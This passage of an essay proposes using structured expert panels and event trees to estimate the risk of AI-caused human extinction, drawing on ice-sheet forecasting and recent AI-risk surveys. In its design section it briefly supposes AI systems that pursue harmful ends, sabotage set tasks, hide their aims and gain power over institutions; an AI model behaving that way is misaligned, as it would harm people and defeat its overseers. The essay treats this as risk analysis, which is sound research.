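Experts often do badly on these tests. Colson and Cooke found that in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Colleagues' opinions of an expert did not predict the expert's score well. When the researchers used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

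This is a good record, though one of the people reporting it invented the method. According to *The Classical Model*, an overview of the method, some specialists in expert judgment consider it unsuitable. In 13 of the 33 studies, the best-performing version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert, so the pooled result was one person's opinion.

### Melting ice

Researchers have used Cooke's model to forecast the collapse of large ice sheets, which nobody has observed. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. With 5 °C of warming, the median answer was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. When they added other causes, such as the expansion of warming water, the 90% range for the total rise extended beyond two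 metres.

Conditions that speed up melting in one place may also speed it up in another. Including these connections between processes raised the high estimates by roughly 15%.

Critics doubt that test questions can identify the right experts for this. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* argues that it is hard to check experts against known data on a poorly understood process that has never happened before. Someone who accurately predicts next year's snowfall in Greenland may not understand how an ice sheet collapses. The criticism applies more strongly to AI because AI, unlike an ice sheet, can change its behaviour in response to what people do about it.

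### What researchers have tried for AI

In most studies of extinction risk, each participant judges every part of the question. Carlsmith's reviewers each gave probabilities for premises from several fields, and the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 study debated the risk as a whole.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that MIT published in June, came closer to matching questions to each expert's knowledge. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over three rounds. The experts estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Assuming no new precautions, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons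 design. It fell to 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

The study's threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than extinction. More than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) would count, and so would $100 billion in losses without any deaths. The 18 figures also can't simply be combined. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under two headings.

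The study divided the questions by subject, but all the participants qualified as experts on AI risk. Those who answered the questions about weapons were therefore AI experts who said they knew about weapons, and they might have had no training in virology or military planning. The assumption about precautions was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined different policies. Panels that rely on one another's answers would need much more exact descriptions of what to assume.

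The Forecasting Research Institute has tried using AI models as forecasters. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September the median was a 0.47% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the institute's human experts had given 2%. The four models all come from Anthropic or OpenAI and probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

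AI models could still help with event trees, which can have thousands of branches, far more than people have time to judge. But each branch is a conditional question, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested this about a year earlier. He adds that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave it only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. That November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

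*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is probably the closest anyone has come to giving one step in the argument to the discipline that studies it. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if language models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. This division of labour is sensible because AI specialists can test whether a model has the ability, and biologists can judge what would follow if it did.

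### A design for extinction

A study of AI extinction could extend this to all six links, with a separate panel for each.

| Link | Who would judge it | Possible test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds advanced AI | AI researchers, economists who study chips and energy | How will the next models score on unpublished tests? |
| The AI pursues harmful ends | Alignment researchers, investigators of AI incidents | How often will a new model sabotage a set task? |
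| The AI gains power | Security engineers, military and business analysts | How many banks will let AI agents make payments next year? |
| Institutions fail to stop it | Political scientists, lawyers, former regulators | How long will governments take to respond to the next incidents? |
| It has the physical means | Virologists, weapons specialists, manufacturing engineers | What will unpublished laboratory trials find? |
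| Everyone dies | Epidemiologists, food scientists, anthropologists | How much food do remote communities store? |

With ten people on each panel, the study would need 60 experts, fewer than a quarter as many as MIT's. The panels could follow the IDEA protocol. The organisers could use the test questions to weight experts within each panel, so that a biologist's score on biology has no effect on the forecast of AI progress.

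Each panel would also have to give the next one more than a single probability. Like the NRC's analysts, the organisers could sort the possible AIs into a few types and ask each later panel about every type separately. The table below uses two types and invented figures. Each row assumes that the steps in the rows above have happened.

| Step | AI about as able as the best people | AI far more able |
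|---|---|---|
| People build it and it pursues harmful ends | 10% | 5% |
| It gains power and institutions fail to stop it | 10% | 60% |
| It has the means and everyone dies | 5% | 50% |
| All three | 0.05% | 1.5% |

The total is 1.55%. If the AI panels had reported only a 15% chance of an AI with harmful ends, without describing it, the later panels would have had to average over the two types. Their estimates would have been about 27% for the second step and 20% for the third, for a total of only 0.8%. The total falls by nearly half because the separate averages don't reflect that an AI able to defeat institutions is also better at killing people.

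Other features could matter as much as ability, such as whether the AI hides its aims or whether governments have already had a serious warning. Three features with two possibilities each would give eight types, still a manageable number of questions for each panel.

AI also differs from a reactor in that later steps can affect earlier ones. A government that shuts down one dangerous model may prevent companies from building the next. To account for this, the organisers could divide the forecast into five-year periods and record which controls were in force and how many robots existed at the end of each. The panels would start the next period from those conditions.

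Even then, several panels could be wrong for the same reason. For example, if clever reasoning can replace experiments more often than people expect, an AI would probably be better at both hacking and making weapons. The organisers could ask each panel how it would change its estimates if another panel were far too optimistic. They could then recalculate the total thousands of times, drawing high estimates for related links together. Treating these errors as independent would usually understate the average risk, as it did with the ice sheets.

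### Problems with the design

Test questions would be least useful for the last link, because doing well on questions about food stores is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Even in ordinary uses of Cooke's model, researchers rarely learn the answers to the main questions, and did so in only two of the 45 studies in an early collection. The organisers could calculate the result with both Cooke's weights and equal weights, and be wary if the two results differed greatly.

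The panel on institutions may have the more basic problem that it has no experts to draw on. Colson and Cooke cite the view that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on people's behaviour. If so, the organisers could calculate the risk separately for a fast international response, a slow one and none at all, as in the NRC's treatment of evacuation. This would show how much the response affects the risk without predicting which one will happen.

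The choice of experts could also decide the result. A panel of virologists who study natural epidemics might give a much lower estimate than one that included people who work on mirror bacteria. The NRC tried to balance its panels between industry, the regulator and universities. MIT's study accepted people who nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. Choosing experts at random from each field would reduce this bias. A second panel, chosen separately for the same link, would show how much the estimate depended on who was chosen.

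A figure like 1.55% also looks more exact than it is. The NRC said that its results were subjective because many of the inputs were. It also advised caution about any estimated risk below about one in ten million per reactor each year, since events that nobody had studied could matter more. A tree for AI extinction would surely leave out more than a reactor's does, so it would need a branch for unlisted routes. The organisers should also report a range. Even a range from 0.01% to 20% could be useful if the analysis showed which link caused most of the uncertainty.

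Yudkowsky and Soares would probably call most of the panels pointless. If an AI far more able than people would certainly win and kill everyone, the last two steps in its column should both be 100%. That column would then contribute 5% instead of 1.5%, and only the AI panels would affect it. The design can test this claim because the later panels have to consider such an AI separately. If virologists, soldiers and engineers with no previous stake in the argument independently gave answers near 100%, that would strongly support the claim.

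But the experts may have no good basis for an answer. Colson and Cooke repeat a warning that expert judgment is inappropriate where a field has no relevant expertise or measurements, and give the behaviour of a god as an example. A virologist can reason from known pathogens to what a somewhat better designer might make, but may know little more than anyone else about what a vastly better designer could do. For an AI that capable, the organisers could report the panels' 1.5% alongside the 5% that would follow if the later steps were certain.
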